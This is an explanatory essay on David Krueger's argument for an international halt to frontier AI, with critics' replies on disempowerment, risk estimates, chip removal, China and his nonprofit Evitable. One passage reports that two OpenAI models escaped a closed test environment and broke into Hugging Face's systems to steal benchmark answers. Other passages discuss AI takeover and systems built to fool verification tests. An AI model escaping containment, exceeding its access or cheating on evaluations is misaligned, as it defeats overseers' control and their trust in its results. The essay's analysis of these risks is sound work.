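In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the people in such scenarios are implausibly passive. Jedlička examines the 2025 paper and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and says both include only feedback that makes matters worse. They omit negative feedback, in which people see what is happening, organise and slow it down. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also thinks branching outcomes are more likely than a uniform worldwide decline, because the European Union's worker protections and the Chinese Communist Party's grip on the economy could each lead to a different path from the American one.

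Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of transformative AI become strong enough to redirect AI development. This could happen before the technology arrives and could even prevent its arrival. But Jedlička does not rule out gradual disempowerment, and accepts that some paths may end there, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. Jedlička gives no probabilities and does not claim that the critique is a complete predictive model.

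The criticism is fair, because the 2025 paper says little about revolt beyond assuming that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. But Jedlička's examples also partly support the paper. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, as Jedlička acknowledges. The Hollywood writers won protections because the studios needed them, and AI would remove that leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist.

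### Would aligned AI protect its users?

Other critics accept that institutions may stop needing people, but expect people to have capable AI systems working for them. If alignment works, anyone can ask an assistant whether a policy will cost them their influence and how to prevent that. Shareholders would vote to keep control of AI-run companies and collect the profits. A few people might gain enormous power over the rest, but humans would still be in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that the gradual scenarios are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

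In an online debate, one of the paper's authors answered with a model of two competing teams, A and B, each made up of people and AI. The people in A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in B tell theirs to do the same, but only if the people stay in charge. This condition slows B down, so A wins, and A's people are no longer in control.

A critic replied that B's AI could pursue power just as A's does, then let its people decide how to use that power. If alignment were already solved, the condition would put B at almost no disadvantage. If it were not, B might have to pause to work on it. Suppose that B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything between minus three and plus three months, and that the winner takes everything. Without a pause, B wins half the time. If B spends a month on alignment, it needs a lead of more than one month, which has a probability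 of 2/6. If the work also has a 50 percent chance of success, B wins with its people in charge in 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6 of cases. The drop from 1/2 to 1/6 is large, but it happens only once.

Krueger expected that strong assurance of a system's alignment would likely remain expensive, even if the system is in fact aligned, and that competitors who skip the checks would gain an advantage each time. Alignment with a user's wishes may also protect the user less than it seems to. Someone who wants a comfortable life and never asks about long-term influence can get exactly what they want from an AI assistant while losing that influence.

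The critics have the better argument on whether all humans would lose power, since owners have strong reasons to keep control and aligned AI would help them do it. But this would do little to protect people who own no part of an AI company. Their government would still not need their work or taxes, and a small group with obedient AI could rule everyone else indefinitely.

Gradual disempowerment could also make a sudden loss of control more likely. A co-author conceded online that the paper had not fully explained this connection, and compared gradual disempowerment to a race to develop AI, which also raises the risk of an AI takeover. If AI already ran a country's factories, police and media, people would have few means left to stop a system that was becoming prepotent.

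## Why does he want frontier AI development stopped, and what do critics answer?

Krueger wants governments to halt frontier AI development everywhere before anyone builds a superintelligence. His case comes down to four premises:

1. If nobody intervenes, companies will probably build superintelligence within about five years.
2. Nobody knows how to make it safe or how to check that it is safe, so building it would probably cause human extinction or something as bad.
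3. Milder measures would not reduce this risk to an acceptable level.
4. Governments could stop development, at a cost that is small compared with the risk.

### How likely, and how soon?

At a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026, Krueger put the risk above 50 percent if nothing is done, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He thought superintelligence might take about five years and said he would be surprised if it took 20. Both figures are personal judgements. He based the short timeline on the claims that AI already writes almost all of the leading companies' code and that these companies are trying to automate AI research itself. To explain the high risk, he compared humanity to species that people have wiped out by destroying their habitats for other purposes.

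He also told the panel that, according to several surveys, most experts who publish in the top venues see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad. The best-known survey only partly supports him. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave such outcomes a probability of at least 10 percent. The median was 5 percent on most wordings, and 10 percent when the question was about people failing to control advanced AI. Krueger's "most" is therefore correct for only one wording, where the figure was 51 percent. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That is much later than Krueger expects, though AI has advanced a great deal since they answered.

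Krueger thinks that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction in the next ten years would be reason enough to stop developing frontier AI, so his case doesn't depend on his own estimate of the risk.

### Why not something milder?

Many people would rather make companies test their models before release. Krueger answers that such a rule amounts to a halt if the models can't pass, and protects nobody if they pass tests that can't establish safety.

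Some companies have promised to pause if their models become too dangerous. In *Stop AI Now*, Krueger doubts that they could do so at the critical moment, since their leaders already say they would like to slow down, yet they keep going. One such promise was tested in the summer of 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought this might have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to stop development. OpenAI, which was itself the judge of whether its pledge applied, did not confirm whether the threshold had been crossed. It locked away the unreleased model involved and, according to Axios' *Labs are begging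 for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), paused parts of its frontier development. Krueger argued online that OpenAI should have to demonstrate with very high confidence that no copy of the model had escaped.

Other safety researchers want to keep building until the danger is clearer, because more advanced models would be better subjects for alignment research and could do some of it themselves. Krueger objects that developers would have to know where the danger begins, stop before they reached it, and keep the ability to stop in the meantime. If each of these had an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of all three would be about 51 percent (0.8³). He also thinks the danger could arrive suddenly, for example if researchers find a much better learning algorithm.

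But Krueger's plan also needs several things to go right. The US government has to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China, and get the rest of the world to join, and he expects this to take a long time. So multiplying probabilities doesn't favour either plan. His better argument is that stopping gets harder every year, as AI companies grow richer, chips accumulate and more of society depends on AI.

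A pause by the United States alone would be quicker, but Krueger expects it would last a few months or years at most before the race resumed. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can postpone superintelligence but not prevent it. Krueger's objection to a short pause also applies to a fixed date, because nobody can promise to solve the necessary problems by then.

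### Is stopping easier than regulating?

Krueger argues that a halt to frontier AI development would be easier to enforce once countries had adopted it. He deliberately leaves aside the politics of getting them to adopt it.

If the United States and China agree to allow only certain kinds of AI, each has to know where the other's chips are and what they are computing, and the two have to agree on which computations to permit. Permitting existing models and banning further training would be simplest, but engineers can make a model more powerful without training it, by giving it better tools and instructions, and users can break a forbidden task into permitted pieces. If the treaty allows new models that pass agreed tests, each country has a reason to push for tests that suit its own systems and to build systems that fool the other side's tests.

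A halt that removed the chips would also leave more time to deal with cheating. A country that quit a treaty with its data centres intact might train a dangerous system in months, or adapt an existing one in days. If it first had to rebuild the chip industry, other countries would probably have years to find a peaceful solution.

One reader objected online that breaking a treaty is just as political as refusing to sign it, so if Krueger may assume that governments adopt a halt, he could equally assume that they comply with regulation. Krueger called this a good point, but answered that one may imagine choosing the policy, not controlling how people behave afterwards. That is a fair way to compare enforcement, but the choice of which policy to campaign for also depends on each one's chance of adoption. If a halt had a 5 percent chance of adoption and an 80 percent chance of working once adopted,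 it would succeed 4 percent of the time. A weaker treaty with chances of 20 and 30 percent would succeed 6 percent of the time.

Krueger expects the political disadvantage to disappear. He sees only a narrow window between a public too calm to demand anything substantial and one so alarmed that removing AI chips seems moderate. Even people who don't fear extinction may object to losing their jobs, or to any government or company controlling such a powerful technology. The history of nuclear power suggests that the window may be wider than he thinks. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italy shut its reactors, but France kept its own running under regulation.

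### Removing the chips

In his April 2026 blog post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, Krueger proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. AI progress has relied on huge investments in hardware, and governments can find, count and withhold hardware far more easily than ideas.

Very few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, with optics from the German company Zeiss. Krueger puts Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and China's SMIC further back. He also writes, mistakenly, that most high-quality silicon comes from Spruce Pine in North Carolina. The mines there instead supply very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon, which still makes them a bottleneck.

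Under Krueger's plan, countries would make a joint commitment and check each other's compliance. Governments would compensate the companies they closed and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in chips missing from the official count. He thinks governments might have to watch people who used to work in the industry, but not the whole population. Most AI chips are in data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much power and cooling, and no single TSMC employee knows enough to reproduce the company's chipmaking process elsewhere. He expects far more surveillance if governments wait until dangerous AI is cheap enough for anyone to build.

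One reader asked whether TSMC would have to close entirely under Krueger's proposal, since phones and laptops also need its chips. Krueger suggests in his post that consumers would lose little besides AI if hardware went back ten years, but he sets no exact limit.

Better algorithms are a harder problem. If every year they halved the computing power needed for a given ability, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers need chips to test them. But the claim about surveillance still becomes less convincing the longer a halt lasts, which is a difficulty for a moratorium without an end date.

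### Would China stop too?

Krueger told the Sanders panel that the two most common replies he gets are "what about China?" and that AI is inevitable. The Trump administration makes the argument about China. Axios quotes a Treasury official: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

Krueger answers that the United States has never tried telling China that AI could kill everyone and that both countries need to stop. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist on the same panel, added that the two governments don't need to trust each other, because neither wants a superintelligence to overthrow it.

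Whether that is enough depends on how large each government thinks the danger is. Suppose a government values a joint halt at 3, winning the race and keeping control of the AI at 5, and losing either the race or control at 0. If r is the chance that the winner loses control, racing against a rival that has stopped is worth 5 × (1 − r). At a risk of 10 percent that is 4.5, which is more than the 3 from a joint halt, so the government would rather break the agreement. At 50 percent it is only 2.5, so it would keep the agreement as long as its rival did. But if the rival raced, racing would still be better than stopping, so each side would need proof that the other had stopped.

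The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a weakness in Krueger's reply. A 10 percent risk may be enough reason for humanity to stop but not for a self-interested government. The same problem applies to companies and armed forces, and critics of his posts have argued that the profits and military advantages are too great for public disapproval to matter. Krueger made a similar argument as a student. He now thinks the main obstacle is that policymakers don't know how worried the experts are, and that they will see the incentives differently once they do.

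The evidence about China is mixed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports signs that the race narrative misrepresents Chinese priorities, and that the industry has used it to seek lighter regulation and military partnerships. Two Chinese experts on the Sanders panel, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, had backed a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence. But the government policy Xue described is far milder than closing chip factories. He said it balances innovation and safety and avoids heavy punishments except where there is clear danger to the public.

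Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders beforehand for inviting them. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could do the same. Afterwards, as Pekingnology recounts, a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. His claim assumes that the leading country could control its AI, which Krueger disputes.

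### Power, benefits and doubts about the risk

Enforcement would also give governments a lot of power. Mattila, who is wary of political overreach, points out that enforcement would depend mainly on the United States and China. Krueger replies that regulation would concentrate power more than a halt, because some authority would decide who may use very powerful AI, whereas nobody would have it under a halt. His reply works only if the enforcing governments also give up their own chips, because a military exemption would leave them with the monopoly that critics fear.

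A reader of *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* on the forum LessWrong asked whether Krueger would welcome air strikes on data centres, some of which were under attack at the time. In the post, he lists bombing data centres among the things an early agreement would help avoid, but he doesn't explain what signatories should do about a country that refuses to join.

A halt would also delay any benefits from AI, for example in medicine. Krueger (2026) answers in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. A rough calculation supports him, at least for a short halt. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent 5 percent of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion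 people, so the halt would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. A hundred-year halt would have to lower it by nearly 4 points.

Tegmark hopes to keep many of the benefits by allowing narrow, controllable systems that could help cure cancer. On the panel, Krueger agreed that AI could do great good, but removing the chips would hold back useful systems along with dangerous ones.

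Some critics think he exaggerates the risk. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, has written that alignment will be manageable, and that it is all speculation until someone has a design for human-level AI. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also hold that current approaches are fundamentally limited. In *Stop AI Now*, Krueger briefly replies that this is only their opinion, that many other experts disagree, and that a system with some limitation could still be dangerous. A superintelligence, for example, wouldn't need a sense of smell to take over the world. He is right that disagreement among experts means a serious risk can't be ruled out, but his own estimate of more than 50 percent is also an opinion that many experts reject.

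In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that no evidence could refute predictions of AI catastrophe. They wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, which works on automating jobs and would be hurt by a halt. The complaint is partly fair when applied to Krueger. His timeline could prove wrong, and researchers can test whether trained systems pursue unintended goals. But nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take the resources that people need to survive, so a decision about building one has to rest on indirect evidence.

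On the panel, Zeng accepted that nobody has shown how to keep superintelligence safe, but rejected Krueger's comparison with the species that humans have driven extinct. If people learned to treat other animals better, Zeng argued, they could teach AI to be "super altruistic" and live alongside it. Krueger replied that AI could bring a great future, but that society needs more time to work out how to handle it. The two differ more about the distant future than about present policy. Zeng offered no method for making an AI altruistic, and said that a completely safe AI may be mathematically impossible.

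### Evitable

Krueger named his nonprofit Evitable in response to what he calls the myth of inevitability. In its fundraising appeal, Evitable says its core message is "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice". For 2026, it planned to start with media appearances, and with polls and focus groups to find out which messages work. It then planned to form partnerships with civil society groups and try to turn the US midterm elections in November into a yes-or-no referendum on frontier AI. It wants to attract people who don't see themselves as activists.

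The organisation started small, with a publicist, a consultant and an assistant, and Krueger's sister Gretchen, a former OpenAI researcher, volunteered. When it made the appeal, it was self-funded. Private donors had tentatively promised about $40,000, and it hoped for grants from the Future of Life Institute and others. It warned donors that it might fail to get attention or do harm by polarising the debate or damaging the reputation of AI safety researchers. To avoid such harm, it promised to check facts carefully and avoid hyperbole. Krueger himself is not always so restrained, and told the Sanders panel that people may look back on the present as a time of "collective insanity".

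There is little evidence of Evitable's effect. One donor credited it with opinion pieces in USA Today and the Guardian, and Krueger has spoken to legislators in two countries. This shows that he can reach an audience, but not that he has changed anyone's mind. Tegmark told the panel that attitudes in the United States had shifted remarkably in five months, but the many other people campaigning and the rapid advances in AI could also explain the shift. To measure its influence, Evitable would have to compare people who had seen its messages with similar people who had not.

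### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, with an outside body to hold every company to the same rules. Krueger told Nolan that it would be "insane" to let AI systems design their successors and hand over control unless they were clearly aligned.

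On 12 September Amodei went further and called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes a mixed reaction from policymakers, who were still struggling to balance safety and innovation.

Two days later Krueger told Vennavally-Rao that such calls were "very, very welcome" but did not go far enough, fast enough. He asked instead for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Amodei wants to give safety measures time to catch up. His slowdown could end once they do. Krueger doesn't expect them to catch up in the foreseeable future, so his moratorium could last for decades.
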